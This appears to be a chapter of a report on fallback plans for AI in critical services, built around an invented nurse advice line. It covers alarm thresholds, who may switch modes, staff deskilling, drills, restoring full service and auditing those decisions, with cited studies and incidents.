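Raising a monitor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of real problems. Suppose the usual model misses 1% of urgent calls when working normally and 3% when degraded, and the line tests it every hour on 100 new, invented urgent calls. If three misses in a test trigger the alarm, the line will get about two false alarms a day and take less than two hours on average to detect a degraded model. If the threshold is four misses, it will get a false alarm only about every two days, but detection will take nearly three hours on average.

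If the model degrades twice a year, the lower threshold prevents one or two missed urgent calls a year and causes over 500 extra false alarms. That is clearly not worthwhile if each alarm switches the whole line to another mode, but it might be if an alarm only prompts a nurse to listen to a few calls. A low threshold therefore makes sense for asking a person to check, and a higher one for switching modes.

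An engineer can calculate these consequences but has no special authority to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed heart attack. The study of the symptom assistant shows how much a threshold can depend on judgement. The study set a limit of 5% for missed urgent cases and six times that, 30%, for cases rated too urgent. It also required the whole margin of error to fall below the limit. The assistant failed because its miss rate was 6.9%, with a margin of error from 4.6% to 9.8%. It would have passed if a service had required only the best estimate to be below 10%.

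Each threshold therefore needs an owner who chooses it, can explain it and will act when the model crosses it. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that many institutions use AI without lasting arrangements for monitoring it, so a degraded model may stay in use. It recommends assigning owners and "stop rules".

### Letting software make the switch

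Software can respond to a trigger within seconds at any hour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, recommends automatic protection against physical dangers that develop too fast for people, such as a fall or a collision. It recommends that people decide when the situation is ambiguous or the consequences are serious, provided there is time. The advice line has both kinds of problem. If the model stops answering, callers hear silence and the right response is obvious, so software should switch at once. If the share of urgent ratings has drifted down, somebody needs to find out why, and a few minutes of thought will probably help more than a fast response.

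*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic trigger on a Chinese solar telescope, where deployment of an AI control system began in April 2026. A monitoring program keeps checking that the main language model, which runs on remote servers, is available. If three checks in a row fail, each after five seconds, the telescope switches to a reduced mode within a minute. The programs that examine its images then send plain summaries of the data, and the design calls for a smaller model at the station to make the decisions. If that fails too, an older rule-based program takes over, and after that a human observer. One successful reply from the main model restores normal operation. The system logs the time of every switch.

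This suits a telescope, where a bad decision mostly wastes observing time and separate safeguards block dangerous commands. A triage service would need more. The checks only establish that the model replies, so they would miss silent degradation. Tong and colleagues had not yet compared the smaller model with the main one because the station lacked the hardware, so nobody knows how much worse the reduced mode is. Because one reply is enough to switch back to the main model, an unreliable connection could make the telescope alternate between the two. On the advice line, each switch would add to S.

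An automatic trigger can also make a small fault larger. During a major outage in October 2025, Amazon's cloud service added new servers before their network connections were ready, so its automatic health checks marked working equipment as faulty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the checks alternated between failing and passing, which overloaded the checking system and caused it to take healthy capacity out of service. Engineers turned off the automatic switching at 9:36 am, which solved that part of the problem, and turned it back on at 2:09 pm. Amazon then decided to limit how much capacity the system could remove in this way. The advice line's trigger should have a similar limit, and staff should know how to turn it off.

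### AI models that misuse the fallback option

Sometimes the AI itself decides when to use a fallback, as the weaker model does when it passes doubtful calls to nurses. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models do this. It tested four small open models, built to choose quickly from a fixed list of options, on questions from three public datasets, one of which contains bank customers' requests.

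Each question had fifteen ordinary options and a fallback called "Other". The researchers included the correct category among the ordinary options in half the versions and replaced it with a wrong one in the rest, so that the model should have chosen "Other". They also described the fallback in two equivalent ways, either by listing the categories it covered or by saying that it covered everything the other options didn't. A reliable model would get all four versions of each question right.

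The models did this for between 18% and 81% of the questions, depending on the model and the dataset. The most striking result came from 329 questions that one model had already classified correctly in a separate test. The model chose the right option 97.9% of the time when it was on the list, but chose the fallback only 23.1% of the time when it should have. Changing the threshold for choosing the fallback raised the same model's correct use of it from 22.6% to 75.6%, but also raised unnecessary use from 1.4% to 20.6%. Some models made mistakes even when the researchers told them the correct category.

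The study covered small models and simple sorting tasks, and one of the four models did well on most of them, so larger models may be much more reliable. The advice line still has good reason to test the hand-off to nurses separately from the model's medical accuracy, because a model could recognize a possible stroke and still fail to pass the call on. The line could also let the model name the problem and have ordinary software decide where the call goes. When Xie and colleagues tried that with the model above, the share of questions it handled correctly both when the right option was listed and when it was missing rose from 21% to 65.8%, which is a large improvement but still far from good enough for strokes.

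### Who should approve an automatic trigger?

The person who must approve a manual switch should also approve the trigger for an automatic one. Approving the trigger means accepting the risk of every switch it will make, including those that happen while everyone with authority is asleep. On the advice line, that person is the medical director. The engineer should propose and test the threshold, and the senior nurse should confirm that the nurses can take the extra calls. The provider can advise, but it doesn't know the line's callers or how many nurses are on shift.

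Nuclear power has a stricter version of this rule. Federal regulations, in the eCFR, make the settings of a reactor's important automatic protective devices part of its technical specifications, which the NRC has to approve. An engineer therefore can't adjust a setting without approval because a device trips too often. Until triage models have a similar regulator, the medical director's signature is a reasonable substitute.

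A medical director who doesn't understand the statistics could easily sign whatever the engineer suggests if the document describes the setting only as "an alert at four failures per hundred". This is less likely if the document includes the practical consequences: a false alarm every two days and about three hours of worse triage before anyone notices a fault. A director who can't choose between thresholds on those terms probably shouldn't be accepting the risk by hand either.

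The approval should also have limits. A trigger that sends 90 calls an hour to nurses is safe with twenty on shift, but with eight the queue would grow by 42 calls an hour. The software should therefore check the staff roster before it switches, and the approval should lapse whenever the usual model or the fallback changes.

On the advice line, engineers need the director's agreement to make a trigger either more or less sensitive, because an oversensitive trigger keeps sending callers into a queue. In a reactor, a more sensitive trigger is generally safer, since shutting down is usually the safe choice. The engineer on duty should still be free to turn off a trigger that is plainly misfiring, as Amazon's engineers did, but should then phone the director, because somebody will have to watch the model until the trigger is back on.

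## Can people and backup systems carry the work?

A medical director can approve a trigger that sends calls to nurses, but the nurses may not be able to handle them. If there are too few nurses, or they no longer know how to triage without the model, the authority to switch to a human queue is of little use.

Shelby argues that a fallback an organization has documented but not resourced is not a control, so nobody should count it as reducing the risk. Firms routinely name human oversight as their answer to AI failure, but Shelby counts it only if the people are available, can still do the work without the AI, and practise often enough to keep that ability. Shelby offers no measurements to support this, but other researchers have tested parts of it.

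### What a human fallback needs

A human fallback needs far more staff for a long failure than for a short one. If the invented advice line needs twenty nurses answering calls at all times, twenty people can cover one eight-hour shift, but a full day takes sixty, and a longer failure takes more because people need days off.

The nurses also need to have kept up their skills. A nurse who has taken no calls for two years may be slower to recognize a heart attack that feels like indigestion.

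Staff also need information, such as the caller's record and callback number. If they normally get these by asking the model, they may not know where else to look.

Finally, they need recent practice. Even an excellent nurse may not know where the printed cards are or how to log in to the old call screen. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on landing approaches flown by hand and found recent practice mattered more than total flying experience. The line should therefore record when each nurse last worked without the model, as well as how many years they have been nursing.

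### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The AI was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

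The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked both before and after AI was introduced. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. If AI caused the whole fall, doctors later working without it missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in seventeen.

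The AI may not have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload might explain it. But the number rose mainly because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for the patients in the study. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less.

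The suspension may also have changed which patients came. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for everything, and they didn't know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the later patients, a smaller share than they had found before without it. This would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas, although that doesn't explain the whole difference.

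*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent looking, and that the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, did not fall significantly either. In reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other doctors, the researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating.

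Later results have been more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment.

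This doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had also gained more than a year of practice, which could have hidden a loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at one centre, likewise found no decline in performance in procedures without AI, but it ran for three years, so practice could have hidden a loss there too.

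The Polish study measured doctors who still used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured doctors who no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using the AI. Even if they are right, that would be little help to a hospital in an outage, because the first hours without the AI come straight after a period of relying on it.

### What happens when people suddenly lose AI help

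*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people solved fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for the first twelve problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those last problems, compared with 74% for people who never had the assistant, and they skipped more of them.

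However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by using the AI. A second experiment fixed this flaw, and the gap shrank to 71% for people who had been given the AI against 77% for those who hadn't. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways. The participants were also online volunteers whose pay didn't depend on their answers, and a nurse with a frightened caller on the line would probably try harder than they did.

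The risk may be greater for people who are still learning. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did 48% better than other students in practice, but then 17% worse in an exam without it. The review distinguishes losing a skill from "never-skilling", or failing to learn it. On the advice line, a nurse hired after the model arrived might never take enough calls to become good at triage.

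Managers can't learn much about whether staff could do the work alone by watching them do it with the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), judging people by their speed at logic puzzles with AI help overestimated how well they later did on their own. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes an informal workshop in which a couple of radiotherapy planners had to make a treatment plan from scratch without their usual AI. The researchers interpreted the result as a clear loss of skill. So few people prove little, but the clinic could have run the same exercise at any time and probably would have learned more from it than from the AI's good results.

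Some people get better at their work by using AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose AI suggested chat replies. Workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average with the AI. When it failed for a few minutes or hours, workers who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before using it. This gain during outages appeared mostly among workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough, and they measure speed rather than quality.

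Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 also did less damage than one might expect. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian software developers' output, and some improvement among the less experienced. But ChatGPT had been available for only four months, so not many developers could have come to depend on it.

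The support workers probably kept their skills because they still dealt with every customer themselves. On the advice line, the model handles whole calls, so the nurses get neither practice nor advice from the model. The line could give nurses a regular share of calls, with the model suggesting questions. This would cost more than leaving every call to the model, but it might give the line a better fallback.

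### Finding information without the AI

Losing an AI also means losing a way to look things up. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to go four working days without them and keep a diary. The participants struggled to turn questions into search terms, underestimated how long tasks would take, and put some off until the study ended. Several accepted lower-quality work. Many were reluctant to ask other people for help, although some who did found it more useful than the AI.

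Most of the participants were students or people in their twenties, and none ran an emergency service. Still, a nurse can't postpone a caller with chest pain. The line needs a copy of essential records and guidance that nurses can search without the model. It also needs a senior nurse assigned to answer colleagues' questions during a failure. Its staffing plan should use nurses' measured speed without the AI, since people's own estimates may be too optimistic.

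### When the fallback is another model

Replacing one model with another avoids most of the staffing problem, but the new model may not do the same job. A deployer usually spends months adjusting the prompts, or written instructions, that it gives its usual model. For example, the advice line's usual model might label a call "urgent-2", which the line's software recognizes, while the substitute writes "urgent, level 2". The software may then put the caller in the routine queue, even though the substitute assessed the call correctly.

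Some evidence of this problem comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), in which Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's layout could move one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A layout's performance on one model was a poor guide to its performance on another. They tested older and smaller models, and current ones are probably less fragile. More recent results from Xie and colleagues also differed widely between models.

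Shelby recommends a software layer between the service and the model, so that engineers can replace the model without rewriting everything else, and advises firms to avoid features that only one provider offers. These measures make the connection easier to switch, but they can't ensure that two models produce the same assessment of a call. Avoiding provider-specific features may also make the service slightly worse in normal use. It seems better to keep a separate, tested set of prompts for the substitute model and to run the whole service on that model regularly.

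The substitute may also be overloaded. On June 4, 2024, ChatGPT went down, and Anthropic's Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had problems at about the same time. TechCrunch speculated that ChatGPT's users may have overwhelmed the other two. A critical service could pay its second supplier to reserve computing power, because an ordinary account may not guarantee any.

Two suppliers can also depend on the same company. In November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who kept one website as a backup for the other could have had trouble with both. A deployer therefore needs to ask each supplier which cloud, network and login services it uses. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, but asking takes little effort.

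A model on the deployer's own servers avoids both problems as long as the servers can handle the full workload. The Chinese solar telescope's smaller model was documented, but it still lacks the hardware it needs to run.

### Should a service have to prove its fallback first?

Under one AI safety proposal, an organization should prove it can run safely without AI for 72 hours before it lets AI run a system. It would have to show how long its staff take to regain control, how many errors they make, and how many of them have practised.

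The proposal makes the most sense for a chemical plant, where separate safety equipment can shut down the process if people can't manage it. An advice line can't be shut down safely in the same way. Its twenty nurses also can't handle a normal day's calls, as the earlier queue figures showed, so a rule requiring full service without the model would effectively ban it. That would be a bad result if the model lets the line answer callers who would otherwise wait for hours.

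A better rule would require proof only of a minimum service, like the one Perez proposes. Even this is hard, because only 30 of the line's 300 calls an hour are urgent and somebody has to find them among the rest. A recorded menu could help, though some callers having a heart attack will mistake it for indigestion and press the wrong button.

The test is also easiest to pass before launch, when the nurses are still doing the work every day. The line is more likely to fail it two years later, after people have left and those kept on through several rounds of budget cuts have taken on other duties. A service should have to repeat the test for as long as it uses the AI.

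### The cost of staying ready

Besides the cost of keeping nurses in reserve, practicing without AI can make care worse. In Pedersen and colleagues' study, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients when they used AI, compared with 31.9% before and 36.3% afterwards. For every 100 patients these doctors examine without AI for practice, perhaps three to eight more might go home with an undetected polyp. Experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so practicing without it did their patients no measurable harm. Practice may therefore do the most harm to patients of the doctors who most need to build their skill.

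Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulations, and separate audits of performance with and without AI. Simulation protects patients but is less realistic. The advice line could also ask a nurse to rate the urgency of a real call before seeing the model's rating. If the model rates the call as more urgent, the nurse reconsiders before the caller hangs up. This gives the nurse real practice, and the caller keeps most of the AI's benefit. However, a nurse who knows the model will also rate the call may be less careful, so the line would still need some sessions without it.

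Practice costs less than a standing reserve. If each of sixty nurses spends four hours a month on calls without the model, the total is 240 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs, and the nurses answer real callers during that time. Keeping twenty extra nurses on every shift would cost many times more. It is probably sensible for most services to pay for the practice, keep a small reserve, arrange to borrow staff from clinics, and accept that clinic patients will wait longer when staff are borrowed.

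### How a drill would test the fallback

A useful drill begins when the model stops, so that it includes the time it takes to notice, decide and call people in. The line could turn off the model for one region on an ordinary evening and mix invented callers with real ones. Nurses shouldn't know which callers are invented. The model should stay on standby, and the drill should end at once if real urgent callers start waiting too long.

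The pass marks in this table are invented, and a real service would need clinical advice to set its own.

| What the line needs | What the drill measures | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Enough staff | Time until twenty nurses are taking calls, and whether the next two shifts are full | 30 minutes, with both shifts full |
| Retained skill | Urgent invented callers whom nurses rate too low | None in 100 |
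| Information without the AI | Calls in which the nurse finds the caller's record | 95% |
| Recent practice | Nurses who have worked without the model in the past three months | 90% |

If the nurses miss none of 100 urgent invented callers, their true miss rate is probably below 3%. If they miss none of only 20, it could still be nearly 14%. The line might need several drills to reach 100 callers, and the result would describe the team rather than each nurse, since each would take only a few calls. A one-hour drill also won't show how people perform at the end of a second night, so the line should occasionally run a longer one.

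The substitute model needs its own drill with the same invented callers, the real software and the expected number of calls. Engineers should check where each call ends up as well as whether the model rated it correctly.

### Who should certify that the fallback is ready?

The finance director shouldn't certify the fallback, because an honest assessment might show that the line needs more nurses. The provider has a similar conflict because it wants to sell the AI, and the team that introduced the model will want to keep it. The head of nursing knows the staff best but may be under pressure to say that the line can cope.

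A senior nurse from another service could watch the drill and sign the results, and an outside engineer could do the same for the substitute model. A bank could use its internal auditors. The medical director should then decide whether the results are good enough, because the director may have to rely on the fallback at 3 am. Shelby argues that a senior manager who can't describe the fallback for a critical AI system has a gap in accountability. A director who had attended at least one drill would be much less likely to have that gap.

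The certificate should state what the drill showed, such as "twenty nurses for eight hours, with records available". It should expire after perhaps six months, or sooner if the line changes its model, call software or number of nurses. If the finance director cuts the nursing budget, the certificate lapses that day, and the duty manager's list of available modes should no longer include the human queue at its old capacity.

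## Who may restore full service, and how is the decision audited?

Even a certified fallback is meant to be temporary. When the provider tells the advice line that its usual model works again, someone must still decide whether to send callers back to it. This decision to end a reduced mode and rely on the full system again is called return to service.

### Why a repaired model may not be ready

The model may have changed while it was unavailable, as Fable 5 had when it was restored with a stricter filter. The line now has paper notes that the model can't read, and some of the people who rang during the failure will ring again. If the repair fails an hour after full service resumes, staff will have to switch to reduced service and back again.

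The pressure to restore full service is strong, often for good reasons. *Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* explains that tumours can grow faster when patients miss radiotherapy, so a clinic recovering from ransomware needs to restart quickly. But errors are more likely when treatment restarts. On the advice line, the pressure comes from tired nurses and a finance director who is paying for agency staff.

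Testing a repair before restoring the usual model adds little harm compared with restoring a model that is still faulty. Suppose the line is using the older model with nurses' help, which causes 4.5 units of harm an hour, where one unit is an hour of waiting by an urgent caller. The usual model causes 3 units an hour when it works and 9 when it is degraded, and staff take about three hours to notice the difference. If the repair worked, an hour of tests adds 1.5 units of harm. If it didn't, skipping the tests adds 17.5, including the harm from switching again. Testing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the fault remains is above about 8%.

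The sum is different when nurses work alone, because their second hour without a model adds 27 units. The line should then move to the older model with nurses' help before it starts testing. Staff will feel less pressure to resume too early if they can sustain the reduced mode they are in.

### Restarting in order

Engineers should first check what has been restored, including the model's version, filters and routing, then run test calls through the whole service. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends validating a correction before the system returns to service. It suggests targeted tests for minor changes and possibly a fresh evaluation for changes to core behaviour.

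Next, staff must deal with messages that were in transit when the model stopped. ONC warns that improperly restarting a connection between two systems can lose or corrupt these messages without warning users. Its guide advises hospitals to make sure the buffers, where messages wait to be sent, are empty before stopping or restarting a system. It also recommends a written procedure for starting, stopping, testing and monitoring each connection.

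Suppose 14 of the model's ambulance requests are stuck in a buffer. If an engineer restarts the connection, 14 ambulances may set off for callers nurses dealt with hours ago. If the engineer deletes the requests, a caller everyone overlooked will get no ambulance. A nurse therefore has to check each request against the notes before the engineer clears the buffer.

Staff then enter the paper records. ONC recommends entering items such as orders as coded data, scanning whatever staff don't type in, and matching each new patient's temporary number to a permanent record. Copying introduces mistakes, and *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* lists transcription errors as a possible flaw in its data.

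Entering the notes taken during the failure into the computer is more urgent when an AI reads the records. Until those notes are entered, someone who rang the advice line twice during the failure looks to its model like a first-time caller. The line can restore full service before every note is entered, but it should send anyone who rang during the failure to a nurse until their notes are in the computer.

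This work needs clinicians as well as engineers. After the explosion at Beirut's port, one hospital had to reconcile several casualty lists. *Beirut Port Blast* reports that nobody had planned how to clean up the emergency department's electronic dashboard, so the hospital had to set up a group of clinical and IT staff to do it.

Finally, the line brings the model back in stages, perhaps starting with minor illness in one region while nurses recheck some of the calls. A hospital described in *When all computers shut down* was similarly cautious after a cyberattack, building a new network and letting staff use each restored database only after someone had approved it.

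Everyone on shift also needs to know the exact time of each change. ONC advises hospitals to have a channel that doesn't depend on the same computers for telling clinicians that the system is back and ready for use. The extra nurses should stay until the model has handled the full number of calls for an hour or two.

### Certifying the repair and accepting the risk

Certifying a repair means stating facts, for example that engineers found and corrected the fault and that the model then passed their tests. Accepting the risk means judging that those facts are enough to justify restoring full service tonight on this particular service. On the advice line, the engineer could certify the software, the clinical lead could certify the test calls and the state of the records, and the medical director could accept the risk.

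The line needs the provider's evidence, but its own staff should run at least some of the tests, because the TSB case showed the risk of an executive relying on a supplier's assurance.

If the service is large enough, one person should certify the repair and another should accept it. An engineer who has spent six hours on a fault will want to believe it is fixed, and a director who didn't do the repair finds it easier to ask difficult questions. In a small clinic at night, one doctor may have to do both. That doctor could at least read the test results to a colleague over the phone before deciding.

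Sometimes a fault disappears without anyone finding its cause. The engineer can then certify only that the model passes its tests today. The director might still accept the risk, but should keep more nurses on shift and have them recheck more calls.

The person on shift needs the power to enter a reduced mode alone, but can usually wait for someone else's approval to restore full service, since that is less urgent while the reduced mode is working adequately. If it isn't, for example because too few nurses have come in and 300 people are waiting, the delegation could let the duty manager return minor-illness calls to the model while trying to reach the director. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sets a sensible general rule for robots, that a system should resume only after someone has resolved the problem and renewed its authority to act.

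### Reduced modes that expire

A reduced mode can continue for weeks because nobody ends it. The advice line's older model, running alone, misses 0.9 urgent calls an hour. The medical director may have accepted missing about four calls in four hours, but probably never considered missing about 150 in a week.

An expiry time forces someone to reconsider the decision. Perez proposes that government orders to stop an AI lapse after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. Each order would also give its reasons, set the conditions for resuming, and specify who may certify that the service has met them. H.R. 9917 sets neither a time limit nor conditions for resuming, although it would make companies preserve a stopped model and its monitoring data.

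When a government's stop order expires, the company may run its model again. The same rule would be dangerous on the advice line, because it would send callers back to a model that nobody had certified. If nobody has renewed the reduced mode by the deadline, the line should stay in that mode until someone decides whether to restore full service. The software should phone the medical director, then the chief executive, and keep phoning until one of them makes that decision.

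Each renewal should require a new reason and approval from someone more senior. The incident commander might approve the first four hours, the medical director the rest of the day, and the chief executive anything longer. Renewals can still become automatic, so after perhaps a week the line should stop renewing and assess the older model as if it were choosing a new one, because by then the older model is the normal service.

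### What the record should contain

An auditor needs to know what the decision-maker knew, could have done and was allowed to do. The table shows two entries for the advice line, with invented details.

| Item | Switch to a reduced mode | Return to full service |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Friday, 7:10 pm | Friday, 10:20 pm |
| Trigger | Two nurses separately reported that the model rated chest pain too low | The provider reported a repair at 8:50 pm |
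| Information available | The model missed 4 of 100 urgent test calls; twenty nurses on shift; no repair time | The model missed 1 of 200 new urgent test calls; 35 paper notes not yet entered |
| Options rejected | Nurses alone, because the queue would grow by 180 an hour; waiting for the provider, because callers were at risk | Returning at 8:50 pm without tests; staying in the reduced mode overnight, because only eight nurses work after midnight |
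| Authority | Duty manager, under the chief executive's delegation | Medical director, after the engineer and clinical lead certified the repair |
| Limits | Older model; nurses take 90 calls an hour, including all chest pain and breathing trouble | Minor illness first, then all calls from 11:20 pm; nurses recheck twenty calls an hour |
| Expiry | 11:10 pm, unless the medical director renews it | Extra checks end at noon on Saturday, unless the director extends them |
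| People affected | About 840 callers whom the older model assesses alone; about two missed urgent calls expected | Earlier callers go to a nurse until staff enter their notes |

The test result on the right is fairly reassuring, because a model that still missed 3% of urgent calls would have less than a 2% chance of missing so few in 200.

Staff should fill in the record at the time, because they will remember the options differently once they know the outcome. The line about rejected options is probably the most useful to an auditor and the easiest to skip. A duty manager with a growing queue could dictate all eight lines to a colleague in two minutes.

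*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds a useful check on whether the person receiving control in any handover actually took it. Otherwise the duty manager may believe the medical director is in charge while the director believes the duty manager still is.

The record should also be kept where the AI can't change it. Perez recommends keeping essential records beyond an AI agent's reach, with offline copies that the organization regularly tests.

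### What existing records leave out

American responders who use incident command keep an activity log, form ICS 214, which has space for the time and a description of each notable event. A log like this can show that the line switched models at 7:10 pm, but it has no field for the reason or for the other options the commander considered.

ONC recommends that a group of clinicians and IT staff review any unexpected downtime of more than 24 hours, including its likely causes, how the hospital managed it and how it affected patients. Ten of the 13 practices in ONC's guide reflect federal requirements, but this one and the one on restarting connections don't.

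The 24-hour threshold would also miss most of the important decisions to accept reduced AI capability. Many of the hospital disruptions after the CrowdStrike update were over within hours, and a model that gets worse unnoticed for a month may never count as down. A better rule for AI would be to review every decision to accept a reduced mode, briefly if the system stayed within the limits set for that mode and thoroughly if it didn't.

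DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance, makes firms report major technology incidents to their regulators. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines. A firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, with an update once normal business resumes. The final report is due within a month of the latest update.

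Suppose a bank learns at noon on a Friday that its fraud model has failed, and classifies the incident as major at 3 pm. It must notify the regulator by 7 pm and send the fuller report by Monday evening at the latest, because banks get no weekend extension for either report. A firm that takes longer than a day to classify an incident as major still has four hours from that point, so the deadline partly depends on the firm's own judgement.

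These reports cover how the firm discovered the incident, whether it activated a continuity plan, what temporary measures it took, when it recovered, what the root causes were and how much the incident cost. The European Commission doesn't require firms to state who approved the temporary measures or which alternatives they rejected. A regulator would learn that the bank had switched to its rules engine, but not who decided to accept more fraud to keep payments moving.

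The EU AI Act will leave a similar gap. Perez notes that it requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate automatically. These logs record what the model did, so an auditor can't learn from them why a manager replaced it.

### The attack on Ireland's health service

On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted computers at the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services. The HSE switched off all its IT systems to contain the attack, and many clinicians went back to pen and paper. The HSE's board commissioned an independent review from PwC, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021).

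On 20 May the attackers released a key that unlocked the data. According to the review, it is highly likely that recovery would have taken much longer without it. Even with the key, staff had restored only about half of the HSE's applications by mid-June. By 21 September they had restored 1,075 of 1,087.

PwC found that the HSE had no prepared list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its teams couldn't focus on the most important ones at first. No single senior executive or manager was responsible for cybersecurity. Authority over IT decisions was fragmented, and the organizations connected to the national health network had varying degrees of independence, although they all shared the risk. The interim head of IT had little practical authority over those organizations.

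In December, nearly seven months after the attack and long after the computers were running again, PwC was still advising the HSE to reconcile medical data from its temporary arrangements and to put that work under central oversight.

The review relied on documents and interviews, and PwC didn't independently verify everything it was told. But the review's main findings about ownership would apply to a triage model that many hospitals share. A national team could certify the repair once for all of them, but each hospital would still have to accept the risk for its own patients, because it knows its backlog and how many nurses it has.

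### Judging a decision by its result

Suppose a caller dies after the older model misses a heart attack at 8 pm. Reviewers who know this will probably judge the duty manager's 7:10 pm decision more harshly than if everyone had lived.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments with students that demonstrated this bias. In one case, a physician had to decide whether a 55-year-old man with heart pain should have an operation that would add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. Students rated the physician's decision to operate as better if the patient survived than if he died, even though they had all the information the physician had. When asked, students said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but outcomes affected them anyway.

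An auditor can reduce this bias by reading the decision record and writing down a judgement before learning the outcome. The outcome is still useful for checking the limits. The duty manager predicted about two missed urgent calls in the record, so two misses would not be evidence of a bad decision. Ten would suggest that the older model is worse than expected and that the medical director should change the delegation.

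The people involved should also discuss the emergency among themselves soon afterwards. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples with 2,136 participants. On average, debriefs improved performance by about 25% compared with a control group. The effect size was 0.67, meaning a typical participant who had a debrief did better than about three quarters of those who hadn't.

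Debriefs had a similar effect for individuals and teams, in real and simulated settings, and in medical and other work. This is strong support for debriefing, which takes few resources. It is less certain that a debrief after one AI failure will help with the next, which may come two years later and involve a different model and different nurses.

### Fallbacks that nobody used

If auditors examine only the times when staff switched, staff will soon learn to wait. Auditors would also miss failures to act, which were common in Perez's incident data.

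The HSE missed opportunities of this kind in the Irish attack. PwC found that several signs of the intruder before 14 May had not led the HSE to investigate. On 12 May, one hospital passed on alerts about malicious activity, and the next day the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team about unhandled threats. That hospital and the Department of Health stopped attacks on their own networks.

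Every three months, the advice line could review twenty occasions when an alarm sounded or a nurse complained but the line kept its usual model. Keeping it will usually have been right. The auditor should ask whether someone with authority made that choice and whether the fallback was available. If one nurse had reported the same problem four times, the line may need a lower threshold for switching to the fallback.

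Waiting may have been unsafe even if no harm was recorded. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an absence of recorded harm can reflect limited use, incomplete reporting or chance, and recommends recording near misses and failed recoveries as well as accidents.

### Learning and blame

An honest decision record helps the line learn, but it can also help a lawyer or an employer build a case against whoever wrote it. Staff who expect punishment will write less, and they will probably leave out the rejected options first. Yet the family of a caller who died deserves an explanation, and they would not get one from a record that nobody outside the line may see.

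Separating the debrief from the audit helps. In the debrief, colleagues can discuss what to do differently without rating individuals. The audit can then use the decision record to judge whether people stayed within their authority and acted reasonably on what they knew. The line's promise not to discipline people who act in good faith should cover what they write in the record, although a court may still demand to see it.

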